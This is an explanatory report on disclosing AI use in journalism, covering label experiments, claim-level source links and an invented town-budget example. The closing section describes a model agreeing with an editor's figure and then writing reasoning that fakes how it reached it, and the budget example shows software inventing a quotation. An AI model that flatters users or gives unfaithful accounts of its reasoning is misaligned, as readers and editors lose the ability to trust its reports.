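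GIJN warns that the spread of fabricated news may also make it easier to ignore real investigative reporting. For example, a politician accused of taking bribes could dismiss a genuine document as AI-generated. The warning is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often this happens or whether audiences believe it. The literature review *Breaking the News?* lists economic pressure, lower quality and falling audience trust among the risks of generative AI for journalism. These could reinforce each other, because an outlet that loses income can afford fewer people to check its work.

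### When worry about fakes helps a trusted newspaper

Trust can fall without readership falling. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large and respected German newspaper that employs one of the researchers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people, about 94% of them subscribers, took one of two picture quizzes. One randomly chosen group tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got 28% of its answers right. The other group tried to name the countries where pictures had been taken and got 88% right.

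The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and slightly reduced trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. The reported fall in trust was 0.1 standard deviations in an earlier version of the paper (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) and 0.05 in the 2026 version. The detailed results suggest that the smaller figure applies to individual outlets and the larger one to an index that combines them.

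Yet over the next three days, the people who had taken the AI quiz made about 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper's site than the comparison group. The difference then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the first five days. After five months, the retention rate among subscribers in the AI group was just over one percentage point higher, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations. The researchers estimate that this would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

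Readers may find a newspaper more useful even as they trust it less, because they compare it with the alternatives. Suppose 2 in 100 of its reports are wrong, against 10 in 100 posts in a social media feed. If AI fakes raise these figures to 4 and 20, readers have reason to trust both sources less, but the newspaper's advantage doubles from 8 errors per 100 to 16.

The 1.2-point difference in retention amounts to only about 37 subscribers, because the 6,158 subscribers were split about evenly between the groups. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 points. The extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper heavily, and light readers did not change their habits. A follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust, so the change in attitudes may not last.

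The quiz did not change how much people said they would pay, even though it seems to have kept some of them subscribed. Subscriptions may therefore change even when stated willingness to pay does not. This is a reason for caution about the German experiment with invented outlets, which measured payment only by asking readers about it.

The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment tested the effect of worry about fakes made by others. The newspaper had not deceived anyone, and one of its slogans was that the truth can only be investigated, not generated. Worry about fakes helps a newspaper only if readers believe the paper keeps out more of them than other sources do. A scandal over its own unchecked AI text would give readers reason to doubt that.

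## What showing the work means and the argument for it

Showing the work means publishing enough about an article's sources, steps and checks for an outsider to test its claims. This includes evidence for particular sentences, such as the page of the budget that contains a figure. A newspaper's promise to keep fakes out gives readers no way to check its claims, and neither does a label that says only that the publisher used AI.

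A publisher can put an AI label on an article without naming its sources, and a reporter who has never used AI can link every figure to a document. The difference matters for quotations. Russell and colleagues also ran the detector Pangram on the quotations in 30,462 newspaper articles. It flagged quotations as AI-written in 24% of the AI-generated articles and 3.4% of the human-written ones. But only 29% of the articles with a flagged quotation were themselves AI-generated.

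Some spokespeople probably use AI to write their statements, and a newspaper that prints such a statement from a mayor's office is quoting the mayor correctly. But if the newspaper uses a model to polish what the mayor said at a meeting and keeps the quotation marks, the quotation is false. Readers need the original statement or the recording to tell the two apart.

### A report on a town budget

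An invented example shows what the evidence for a short article might look like. A newspaper gives its software three documents about the town of Eastmere: a 140-page budget, the minutes of a council meeting, and an 18,000-word transcript of the meeting. The software writes this report:

> Eastmere's council has approved a budget of $24.6 million, with 20% more for road repairs. The library will have to wait until 2028 for its new roof. "We can't keep filling the same potholes every spring," said councillor Dana Reed. Higher property taxes will pay for the extra road work.

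An editor, Ruth Hale, reads the report and publishes it.

To check the report, someone first has to split it into claims. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, requires each claim to make sense on its own, be specific enough to verify, contain a single assertion, and keep the meaning of the original text. The opening sentence of the Eastmere report contains two assertions, so its four sentences yield five claims.

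The table records the evidence for each claim. It resembles the records in *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), a system for financial work and general questions. That system gives every claim a status, linked evidence and an owner. Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* uses a similar table for news articles, with one row for each sourced statement.

| Claim | Closest passage in the documents | Operation | Checked by |
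|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $24.6 million budget | Minutes, item 3: "Approved: budget of $24,600,000" | Copied | Hale |
| Road repairs get 20% more | Budget, page 31: "Road repairs: $2,000,000 (this year), $2,500,000 (next year)" | Calculated | Hale |
| The library roof will wait until 2028 | Minutes, item 7: "Deferred to 2028 unless the state awards a grant this year" | Paraphrased | Hale |
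| Reed said, "We can't keep filling the same potholes every spring" | Transcript, 1:12: "We've filled those same potholes every spring since I joined this council" | Copied | Nobody |
| Higher property taxes will pay for the extra road work | Budget, page 12: "Property tax revenue: up $300,000" | Inferred | Nobody |

Only the budget total is entirely right. The other four claims have faults, and each operation needs its own kind of check.

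A program that searches the transcript for an exact match to the words attributed to Reed, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and the shape of quotation marks, finds none. The longest run of words the two versions share is "same potholes every spring", so the writing software has almost certainly turned a remark about the past into a demand. A reader could do the same search by hand, and it would also have caught the false quotation from Pierre Poilievre in the New York Times.

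Checking a quotation against the transcript can fail in two ways. It would accept a sentence attributed to the wrong councillor, so the record should give the speaker and the time. It could also reject a genuine quotation if the transcript has a mistake, and then someone has to listen to the recording.

Redoing the calculation shows that the 20% figure is wrong. Road spending rises by $500,000 from this year's $2 million, which is a 25% increase. The software divided by next year's $2.5 million instead. A reader of the article alone could not have noticed the error, because the article omits both amounts. Hale is listed as having checked this claim, so a name in the last column doesn't guarantee that the claim is right. She may have confirmed the two amounts without redoing the division.

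A newsroom can avoid most such errors by not letting the model do arithmetic. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) describes how American City Business Journals, a group of local business papers, at first let a model do the calculations for stories based on public records, and the model invented numbers. The group now uses AI to organise messy records and ordinary code to calculate and validate. At the same summit, Aaron Brezel recommended spreadsheets over chatbots for large reporting projects because a spreadsheet keeps the source, the extracted value and the formula together.

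A number can also come from the wrong row. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in the work of AI research agents, finds that identifying which entry a claim refers to is harder than judging whether that entry supports it. Eastmere's budget, for example, might list road repairs under both a department and a long-term fund, with different amounts. A link to the row is therefore more useful than a link to the whole budget.

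No simple program can check the sentence about the library. A person has to compare the two passages and notice that the report omits the grant. If the state pays the grant this year, work on the roof won't have to wait.

The claim about taxes fails for a different reason. The extra road work costs $500,000, but property taxes bring in only $300,000 more, which could cover at most 60% of it. The budget also does not assign that money to roads. Reviewers for *NewsBench* call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, so they would probably pass a vaguer sentence such as "taxpayers will help fund the road work". A claim-by-claim record sets a higher standard, because somebody has to find a passage that supports each sentence.

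### Six levels of disclosure

A publisher could show its readers much less than this table, or more. The next table sets out six levels.

| Level | What Eastmere's readers would get | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | "Produced with AI" | None of the claims |
| Process note | A note that software drafted the report and Ruth Hale reviewed it, with an address for corrections | That Hale exists and answers complaints |
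| Source list | Links to the budget, minutes and transcript | Every claim, after hours of reading |
| Claim-level links | A link from each claim to its passage | Every claim, in about a minute each |
| Log of drafts and edits | Each draft, with the instructions, changes and times | When an error appeared and how long the review took |
| Recorded reasoning | The text the model wrote while working out its answer | Whether the stated steps make sense |

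With both the label and the process note, readers have to take the publisher's word. A note that an editor had reviewed the Eastmere report would be true even though four of the report's five claims have faults.

Readers can use a source list to check the claims themselves, but the transcript alone takes about 75 minutes to read. A long list can also exaggerate the evidence, because five links to copies of the same agency report amount to one source. Editor and Publisher's *When AI spots a pattern in news coverage* (2026), an interview with the maker of a tool that traces AI answers to news articles, warns that one story republished under several mastheads can make a pattern look broader than it is.

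Claim-level links spare readers most of the searching. Readers can use them to check whether a passage supports a claim, but the passage itself may be wrong. If Eastmere's clerk had typed the wrong total into the minutes, the report would repeat the mistake, and the linked passage would appear to confirm it.

A log is most useful for finding related errors. It might show that the first Eastmere draft contained no quotation and that Hale then asked the software to add a lively one. An investigator would then know to check other articles where she had done the same. If the log showed that she approved the report 40 seconds after it appeared, she probably didn't review it properly. *Beyond fabrication* describes a proposal for research agents to keep a similar log, so that a checker could compare the numbers in a paper with the results of the experiments. Outsiders would still have to trust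 that nobody had altered the log.

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. For Eastmere, these steps might include the line "$0.5 million of $2.5 million is 20%", which would make the mistake obvious. But the written steps may not match what actually produced the output. Even if they did, they would not be evidence that Reed said those words.

A reader deciding whether to believe a sentence benefits most from a link to the source for that claim. The log and the reasoning mainly help explain an error that somebody has already found, so more disclosure is not always more useful. A publisher could offer only the links, including on articles that people wrote.

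### The argument for publishing the record

The argument starts from the premise that readers cannot judge whether a text is reliable by how fluent it is. Reed's false quotation reads as well as the correct budget total, and readers could not tell which is false from an AI label or a second reading.

An outsider would have to find the budget, learn which meeting approved it and search three files, but the publisher has the documents or could easily keep them. If Hale has already opened page 31 to check a figure, saving the link might take her 20 seconds, or less than two minutes for the whole report. If she has not opened it, saving the link will take longer because she must first do the check she skipped.

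Once the publisher releases the record, other people can find errors. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of a one-person website that had become a key source for chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections. The Post found errors on the site that had reached the chatbots' answers. Visible citations probably made the errors easier to find, because they showed how much the chatbots relied on one obscure source. ChatGPT cited the site far less often after the Post raised the issue, and Microsoft's Copilot did too after the story was published. Anthropic's citations of the site increased, so exposure doesn't always lead to a correction.

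The prospect of exposure should also make publishers check more carefully. An editor who knows readers will see "Nobody" beside a quotation has a good reason to check it first. In the earlier example of a newspaper that saved money by not checking its AI text, checking paid off only if the yearly chance of a scandal was above 6%. Claim-level links could raise the chance above that level. This effect on publishers is the least tested step in the argument, since there seems to be little evidence on whether newsrooms that publish their sources make fewer mistakes.

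If all this works, readers can place more trust in the more reliable outlets. Suppose a careful outlet and a careless one each publish 1,000 articles a year with claim-level links. The careful outlet gets 10 wrong and the careless one 200. If readers find a tenth of the faulty articles, the careful outlet has to correct one and the careless outlet 20. Even people who never open a link could learn from the corrections which outlet to rely on, whereas an AI label would look the same at both.

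But a careless outlet that publishes no links might have no public corrections, and so look better than a careful outlet with one. Readers will trust reliable outlets more only if they come to treat missing evidence as a reason for doubt, which depends on how they respond to links and notes.

### Whether anyone will look

People who favour showing the work admit that most readers won't check anything. Fast Company Middle East's *Media has a trust problem. Could AI be part of the solution?* argues for opening a story's raw material to readers but predicts that only a "curious minority" will explore it.

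But one reader, rival or expert may be enough, because a correction helps everyone who reads the article afterwards. Suppose one reader in 1,000 opens the link behind a false claim, and 30% of them notice the error and report it. With 10,000 readers, the chance that at least one reports it is about 95%. If there were no link and only one reader in 100,000 searched through the documents, the chance would fall to about 3%.

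This works much less well for small outlets. With 300 readers and the same rates, the chance that anyone reports the error is about 9%, even with links. The American audit also found the most AI text at these outlets. Many of them still have print readers, who, as Russell and colleagues point out, can't copy a sentence into a search engine. But readers of a local story are more likely to know the facts. Dana Reed would recognise a false quotation without opening a link, and the town clerk would probably notice the wrong percentage.

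The calculation also assumes that readers notice errors independently. If an error is hard to recognise, thousands of readers may miss it for the same reason. Publishing the evidence makes errors easier to find but doesn't ensure that anyone checks it, and the known cases are mixed. Ars Technica's false quotations came with a link to the source and lasted two days. Peter Vandermeersch also named his sources, but his false quotations lasted for months.

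Publishing the evidence could also become an excuse for checking less. Dylan Freedman of the New York Times distinguishes between AI tools for reporters and AI tools for readers, according to Consumer Reports. A reporter can filter out mistakes, but a publisher must not leave readers to do checks that the tool should have done. Freedman and his colleague James O'Toole try to design software that cannot present an unsupported claim as a verified one. If the software in the Eastmere case had blocked quotation marks around words that were not in the transcript, Hale would never have seen the false quotation.

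Some evidence has to stay private. Fast Company Middle East notes that journalists often hold confidential material and have sources who need anonymity, and that blacking out passages could make suspicious readers more suspicious. A publisher can still say that a claim comes from an anonymous interview and name the editor who checked it, but readers have to take the publisher's word for that claim. Showing the work is best suited to reports made from public documents, which make up much of automated local journalism.

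### What fact-checkers say they need

Experts can catch errors for everyone else only if the record contains the information they need. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) asked ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists, working in countries including Ukraine, Argentina, Nigeria, India and Poland, what they would want from software that checks claims automatically. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in June and July 2024.

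Above all, the fact-checkers wanted to be able to repeat the work. One described the profession's basic rule as the one taught in mathematics lessons: "Show your work. How did you arrive at this?" A Polish fact-checker wanted readers to be able to trace every step, including which database to open and which page to look at. Some avoided paid tools because their readers could not use them to repeat the check. By that standard, a link to a public document is more useful than a log of what a newsroom's private AI system did.

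Eight of the ten said an explanation must give the sources used to check a claim. They preferred original material, such as court documents, official statistics and recordings, to news articles about it. They also wanted to see the exact part of the source that mattered, such as an excerpt or the second at which a video shows signs of manipulation. An American journalist said that even if a tool named its sources, "I would still click through to each of those sources". She would then use the result if it was correct, so for her a link made checking faster but did not replace it.

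Confidence scores were much less popular. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one participant asked. Another said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason, for instance that the scientist behind a key report had often had papers retracted. For Eastmere's tax claim, a fact-checker would learn little from a score of 60%, but would know what to ask the town after reading a note that the budget gives no purpose for the extra tax money.

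They also wanted to know how a tool had searched, in terms they could understand. The American journalist gave the example of a tool that had searched a year of someone's tweets and narrowed them by keyword. Another tool had linked to a 20-page academic paper on its methods, which she found admirable but useless to journalists. Seven of the ten wanted to know about a tool's origins, especially its training data, partly because several had seen tools fail with African accents or languages other than English.

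The participants disagreed about whether an explanation has to match how the software works. Three would accept a simplified account if it gave readers useful clues. The American journalist worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". The two positions may be compatible for claims that anyone can check. If a tool points to the right second of a video, a viewer can see the flaw however the tool found it. But a viewer who is given only the tool's reasoning has nothing else to rely on if that reasoning is inaccurate.

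Fact-checkers' published explanations are tidier than the research behind them. One participant called research "chaotic" and tried to turn it into a step-by-step story. So even the people most committed to showing their work publish a version that others can follow rather than everything they did. This is closer to providing links for individual claims than to publishing a complete log.

Warren and colleagues conducted only ten interviews, too few to show how common these views are, and all were in English. All the participants check facts for a living, so their wishes are weak evidence of what ordinary readers would use. But the argument that one expert can be enough depends on people like them.

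### What publishers and toolmakers do now

The Associated Press set an early example with its automated Apple story, which carried a note containing a label, a short source list and a link to an explanation of the method. But the note did not connect the story's profit figure to a line in Apple's filing, so readers had to find that line themselves. Stuart Myles of the AP has since proposed dividing transparency about algorithmic news into levels.

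Bay City News, a small newsroom in California, publishes accounts of its AI experiments. Trusting News' *How Bay City News Foundation builds trust through transparent AI experimentation* describes a web page with the newsroom's AI policy, a reader survey and articles about each project. In one project, AI turned reporters' stories into a podcast script and then into audio. The newsroom told readers that its first attempt had been boring and not worth the effort. For its automated coverage of the 2024 election results, it also published a playbook that other newsrooms could copy.

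The Bay City News staff believe a simple AI label "does little to assuage a person's concerns". They report very positive reactions to their openness, though some people disliked the use of AI for the podcast. The site has no comment section, so this feedback came largely from conversations with readers and industry colleagues. In terms of the six levels, Bay City News publishes process notes, and they are unusually thorough. Readers can learn from them how an election system works, but a reader who doubts one vote total still needs the official count.

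Sourcebase News comes closer to showing the evidence. The former Washington Post fact-checker Glenn Kessler and the author Ron Suskind launched it in October 2026. AI drafts a daily report on what Donald Trump posted on social media the previous evening, and an editor verifies the claims and decides what to publish. Reporters also use the company's software to search large collections of documents, with citations that lead to the originals. In *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line*, Kessler (2026) promises that articles will always link to the underlying evidence. He adds that finding a document does not establish the truth, since a sworn deposition can contain a lie. This is a founder's promise at launch, so it is too early to tell how well the links will support the articles.

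The New York Times keeps a similar record inside the newsroom. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that more than 100 of its journalists asked an AI system roughly 4,500 questions about the Epstein files, some 3 million pages that the US Justice Department had released. The system contributed to at least 20 stories between February and mid-June. Reporters had to verify its findings against the original documents, and many leads failed this check. Readers benefit from the verification, but they can't repeat the search or see which leads failed.

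Some publishers let readers ask an AI tool about their source material. The German magazine Der Spiegel has made its files on Nazi Party members available through ChatGPT and Claude, Abu-Fadel reports. The Fast Company Middle East writer put every episode of a podcast into Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions from the documents a user gives it. Readers can explore far more material this way than through a list of links, but a language model writes the answers, so careful readers still have to check them against the original file or recording.

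Software can now produce claim-level links automatically. Anthropic offers developers a feature that ties a model's statements to passages in the documents they supply. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds source citations to Claude models*, the financial company Endex reported that made-up sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero with the feature. The figure comes from a customer and combines two kinds of problem, but it suggests that software can reliably link to passages that exist. It does not measure whether those passages support the statements linked to them.

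The most complete system for news is Data2Story, which turns a dataset into an illustrated article. Researchers from Oxford, Stanford and the BBC describe it in *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026). One agent writes code to analyse the data and records which script produced each result. Another, the Inspector, then links each sentence and chart to a line of code or a web address. For an article about the 2026 World Cup, the system found that about four in ten matches were at venues that the players' union FIFPRO rates as an extremely high heat risk. A reader could trace that figure to the schedule and the code that counted the matches.

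To test Data2Story, the researchers had it write 18 articles from datasets that human writers, including some at The Economist, had already covered. A model from a different company then checked the articles by rerunning the code and opening the cited pages. The researchers concluded that the system's greatest advantage was in showing the evidence for each claim, which human-written articles rarely do in the same detail. The comparison was biased toward Data2Story because the checker received the Inspector's record for the AI articles but only the original data for the human ones. The advantage therefore probably reflects record-keeping more than accuracy, and Lin and colleagues state that the links establish traceability rather than factual correctness. A reporter who saved the same links while working could provide much of the same evidence.

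## Experiments on giving readers more than a label

An AI label tends to lower trust slightly, so a publisher might add a source list or a process note to regain some of it. In experiments, a source list seemed to restore most of the lost trust and a process note seemed to lower trust further, but both results are less certain than they appear.

### A label with and without a source list

For *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2024) recruited 1,483 Americans through an online research platform. Each person read one of three stories written by software from HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up. The stories covered the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS group of countries, and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the son of the president at the time. All three appeared under the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. The researchers separately and randomly assigned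 an AI label above the story and a list of sources below it, so readers saw one, both or neither.

Readers then rated the outlet's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. The average was 5.9 without the label and 5.5 with it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is about a sixth of a standard deviation, close to the small average penalty in other research. Yet readers who saw the label judged the story about as accurate and fair as the others did.

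The source list did not significantly raise trust on its own. The outlet scored 5.8 with the list and 5.6 without it. The paper's main claim about sources is that the list "largely counteracted" the label's negative effect when the two appeared together.

These averages are the same in the published paper and in an earlier version, Toff and Simon (2023). The earlier version's appendix also contains the estimates needed to check the claim about the combination. Those estimates imply the following ratings.

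| Average trust in the outlet (0 to 10) | No source list | Source list |
|---|---|---|
| No AI label | 5.90 | 5.92 |
| AI label | 5.30 | 5.63 |
| Loss from the label | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The list therefore offset about half of the loss, but this estimate is uncertain because the 0.31-point difference between the two losses is not statistically significant. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from -0.16 to 0.78 points, so the list might cancel the label's effect completely or make it slightly worse.

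The claim is weaker than it looks. The label had a clear effect without the list and no clear effect with it, but one result can be statistically significant and another narrowly miss significance without the two differing much. Researchers would need about 7,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.31 points.

A publisher that already has to label an article only needs to decide whether to add sources as well. In labelled articles, adding a source list raised trust from 5.30 to 5.63. If the list had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, and a source list is very easy to add.

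It is also unclear why a list would help. The lists named outlets such as Reuters, CNN and the New York Times, and readers may have been reassured by the familiar names. Toff and Simon do not report whether anyone opened a link. The Hunter Biden story had five outlets listed below it, but its last paragraph called Christopher Clark a defendant after the story had correctly introduced him as Biden's lawyer. A list could therefore lead readers to trust a story that contains a plain mistake.

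The label's effect also depended on how much readers knew about journalism. The researchers asked four questions, such as what a press release is. The label lowered trust by about 0.65 points among people who answered all four correctly, but made no clear difference among the few who got them all wrong. Trusting News and Toff later found the same pattern in their first experiment.

More than 80% of the participants wanted news organisations to tell readers about AI use. Of these, 78% wanted a note explaining how AI had been used, which is the kind of notice the second experiment tested.

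### A line or a paragraph about the tool

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, recruited 40 students, researchers and other staff around a research institute's campus. In each of three sessions, every participant read four short articles, two about politics and two about lifestyle. ChatGPT had lightly edited some articles and largely written others.

Nobody saw a notice in the first session. In the other two, one group saw a one-line AI label, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a process note that listed what the AI had done, stated that people had reviewed the article and gave an email address for reporting errors.

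After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source, and they believed their tokens were limited. At the end of each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the invented outlet. The researchers excluded six people who had missed or not read the notice in at least one session, so the results cover 34 people.

| Result | No notice | AI label | Process note |
|---|---|---|---|
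| Decisions to subscribe | 17 of 34 (50%) | 14 of 32 (44%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the outlet (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |

The seemingly large gap in subscriptions comes from very few decisions. People who saw the process note subscribed 10 times, and would have done so about 16 times if they had subscribed at the same rate as those who saw the label. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points in the process note's favour to 39 points against it. Even this range is probably too narrow, because each person made two of the decisions.

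The gap between the process note and no notice is larger, at 22 points, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. It could also be due to the order of the sessions, since everyone read the articles without notices first. By the later sessions people may have been tired, and interviewers had already asked them about their choices. A third group that saw no notices in any session would have shown how much subscriptions fell for these reasons alone.

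The process note significantly lowered trust only in the lifestyle articles. Trust in the outlet and in the political articles was about the same as with no notice. In Toff and Simon's experiment, the label also seemed to reduce trust most in the story about *Barbie*, though each story had too few readers to be sure. Both results are surprising, since other studies suggest that people mind AI more in political news.

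The two notices differed in content as well as length. For a lightly edited article, the label mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the process note mentioned the article's structure, its language and suggestions for fact-checking. Participants may have subscribed less often because they learned that AI had done more, not because the notice was longer.

People checked more sources when they saw either notice. In a session of four articles, they checked about 1.2 sources without a notice, 1.7 with the label and 1.8 with the process note. Prajod and colleagues had intended to treat checking as a sign of distrust, but the interviews did not fully support this. Twenty-two of the 34 participants said they had checked at least one source out of interest or curiosity, while 19 mentioned trust. Four wanted to see how the tokens worked, and eight spent a token because they had reached the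 last article. People who believe their tokens are limited may also save them for later sessions, which were the ones with notices.

A reader's reason for checking hardly matters to the case for showing the work, because a curious reader can find an error as easily as a suspicious one. But in the experiment, a token revealed only the original outlet's logo and a headline. Participants could not use these to test a claim, so the experiment measured interest in sources rather than success in finding errors.

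When the researchers showed everyone both kinds of notice, 22 people preferred the process note and 11 preferred the label. People liked the note's contact address and its assurance that a person had approved the article. About two-thirds therefore preferred the notice that seemed to lose the outlet subscribers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people can appreciate the information in a notice and still be less willing to subscribe after reading it.

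### Evidence about the story and words about the tool

One experiment tested a source list, which adds evidence about the story, and the other tested a process note, which mostly describes the tool.

Suppose an AI label makes a reader doubt that Eastmere, the invented town from the earlier example, will spend 20% more on road repairs. With a source list, she can go to the budget and eventually find the answer. From a process note, she learns that software drafted the report and Ruth Hale reviewed it. This gives her more reasons to think about AI, but she still has only the outlet's word that the figure is right. If readers react this way, a source list could repair trust, while a process note could reduce it further.

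No published experiment seems to have compared the two directly, so this remains a hypothesis. The apparent conflict could also be due to chance, given how uncertain both results are. The studies also used different participants and measures. Toff and Simon had a large online sample read one story and rate the outlet, while Prajod and colleagues had a few people on a campus read four stories and say whether they would subscribe.

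Larger studies also give little reason to think that process notes do harm. In the first experiment by Trusting News and Toff, more detailed notices reduced confidence in the outlet less than a bare mention of AI did. It had more than 100 times as many participants as Prajod and colleagues analysed, so it deserves more weight. But the benefit was largely limited to people who already trusted the news. Those who distrusted it had little confidence in the outlet whichever notice they saw.

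A master's thesis, *Readers' perceived credibility of news stories with AI authorship*, found a clearer benefit from explaining the reporting. Its 262 participants each read three stories, one with no account of the reporting process, one with a brief account and one with a detailed account. Some participants saw only AI bylines and others only human ones. Participants rated both the story and its source as more credible with the detailed account than with the brief one or none. This fits the idea that information about the story helps more than information about the tool. But the account appeared in a paragraph highlighted in yellow, and everyone saw all three versions, so many participants could probably have guessed what the study was about, which may have raised their ratings.

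### Boxes about how a story was reported

Newsrooms were explaining their reporting to readers before language models became common. The Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin used a mock news site to test a box that told readers why and how journalists had covered a story. People who saw the box rated the organisation as significantly more reliable, according to Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019).

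The centre was more cautious in its later account of three experiments. In the first, which had 753 participants and appears to be the one Nieman Lab described, the box did not raise the outlet's overall credibility, though a rating for one quality, such as reliability, can rise even if a broader measure does not. For the second, the researchers made the box more prominent and showed it to readers of USA Today and the Tennessean, and credibility rose. For the third, they showed a less prominent box to readers of three McClatchy newspapers, and it had no significant effect wherever they put it on the page.

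The researchers concluded that a box has to be very prominent to work, and even then it doesn't work consistently. Prominence is a plausible explanation, but the second experiment also switched from a mock site to real newspapers, whose readers may respond differently. The third experiment had only 321 participants, so it would probably have missed a small effect.

Readers can't respond to an explanation they haven't noticed. *Designing for Trust* tracked the eye movements of 90 people as they read local news articles about suicide, each with an explanation of the reporting. According to its summary of earlier research, readers often overlook boxes containing such explanations. A high-contrast box drew attention, but so did an explanation with no box around it. A heavily designed notice may therefore be unnecessary, and it could look like an advertisement.

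These boxes explained the work of human reporters. Reassuring readers with a process note is harder when the article is automated, because the note first has to mention AI.

### What readers say they want to know

*Transparency is More Than a Label* (Cools, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups in which 21 people in the Netherlands discussed AI in news. They wanted the words "generated by AI" to appear with the author, date and place, preferably at the start of an article. Some suggested a logo in a contrasting colour or an official seal. Others wanted several levels of labelling, to distinguish articles that AI had written from those it had only helped with.

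Participants wanted disclosure to vary with the task and the subject. Many thought using AI to write a news story or create a picture should be disclosed, but that using it to correct grammar needed little or no disclosure. They also expected more information about AI in political news than in sport. Several were more willing to accept AI at outlets they already trusted, but one said that finding an article made with AI at a trusted source would destroy that trust completely.

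The discussions took place in the summer of 2024. The examples probably encouraged suspicion, because Cools and colleagues had taken them from websites flagged for publishing AI-generated news. One was a story claiming that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought a yacht with American aid money. People who had just read it may have wanted stronger warnings than they would on an article about a council budget.

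Most of the requests concerned AI rather than evidence for particular claims. But one participant doubted that a label had much to do with reliability, and another pointed out that a text could pass through an AI tool and still be accurate. Cools and colleagues accept that readers need more than a label to decide whether to trust an article, but don't specify what else they need. The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed gave a clearer answer by naming the original sources.

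Based on a survey of 2,000 Americans, Trusting News' *Emphasize human involvement to build trust with your use of AI* recommends that newsrooms' AI notices mention human review, describe the AI's task specifically and explain how readers benefit. Respondents preferred hearing that AI had improved accuracy or depth to hearing that it had helped produce more articles. Whether a notice said "AI" or "automated tool" made little difference.

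The advice to be specific is useful. If Eastmere's readers know that software calculated the percentages, they know which figures to check. The advice to mention human review and benefits is easier to abuse. Trusting News offers a template with blanks for the tool, the check and the benefit, and a careless outlet could fill them in as persuasively as a careful one.

Trusting News tells outlets to disclose when nobody has reviewed the text. The Los Angeles Times ran AI-generated counterpoints to its opinion pieces with a notice that journalists had not reviewed them before publication. Trusting News praised the paper's openness but warned that removing human oversight could increase public scepticism. That scepticism would be reasonable here, since no journalist had checked the counterpoints.

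### Details on demand

Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, argues that neither a short label nor a long note serves readers well. In the small experiment, a long note reduced trust, and readers may scroll past it. A short label avoids that loss but can lead readers to search the text for signs of AI. Prajod proposes offering details on demand, for example through a short notice with a button that opens the full explanation. The idea came from the participants, and 8 of the 11 who preferred the short label suggested something like it.

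A notice with details behind a button lets readers who want more information get it without making everyone else read it. But Prajod's claim that this resolves the conflict between openness and trust goes beyond the evidence, because participants proposed such notices without trying them. If mentioning AI lowers trust, the explanation behind the button can't help a reader who never opens it.

Many readers will not notice the button, as Trusting News and Toff found when they hid a notice behind an icon. In their other experiment, people were most likely to notice the longest notices. A publisher therefore has to keep the AI label visible and hide only the additional detail.

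Prajod also warns that long notes could become dark patterns, which are designs that serve a company by misleading its users. An outlet could look open by publishing a note it expects nobody to read, or by adding a button it expects nobody to press.

Participants also suggested a bar showing how much of an article came from AI, but this could easily mislead. The false quotation from Dana Reed takes up nine of the Eastmere report's 50 words. If AI had supplied only that quotation and a reporter had written the rest, the bar would show 18% AI. Readers might find that reassuring, even though the quotation would be the part most likely to damage someone's reputation.

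### Untested links

Details on demand may work better for evidence than for descriptions of AI use. A link from a claim to its evidence takes up almost no space and need not mention AI, so it should not reduce trust the way a label does.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how readers respond to claim-level links in automated news. Such an experiment would need faulty articles as well as accurate ones. For example, half of the participants could read that Eastmere's road budget will rise by 20%, and the other half that it will rise by 25%, the correct figure. Within each half, some would get a link to the old and new budget amounts. If the links work as intended, they should reduce belief in the wrong figure without reducing belief in the right one. If they increase belief in both, readers are treating the presence of a link as proof.

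An experiment with paid participants could not show how many ordinary readers use the links. If one reader in 1,000 opens a given link, as in the earlier calculation, a sample of 2,000 would include about two who open it. A newspaper could learn much more by adding links to a random half of its automated articles for several months. It could compare how many errors readers reported in each half and how quickly editors corrected them.

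## When a displayed account misleads

A newsroom can publish its sources and steps and still mislead readers. The reasoning it displays may not be what produced the article. A cited document may not support the sentence that links to it. Readers may also trust an article because it has links, without opening any of them.

### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

An explanation of a system's reasoning is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output. A model generates its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer, in the same way as any other text, so those steps may not be faithful. Suppose an editor asks a model to confirm that Eastmere's road budget will rise by about 20%. The model might accept the editor's figure and then write a calculation that arrives at it. A reader would think the model got the figure from the calculation.

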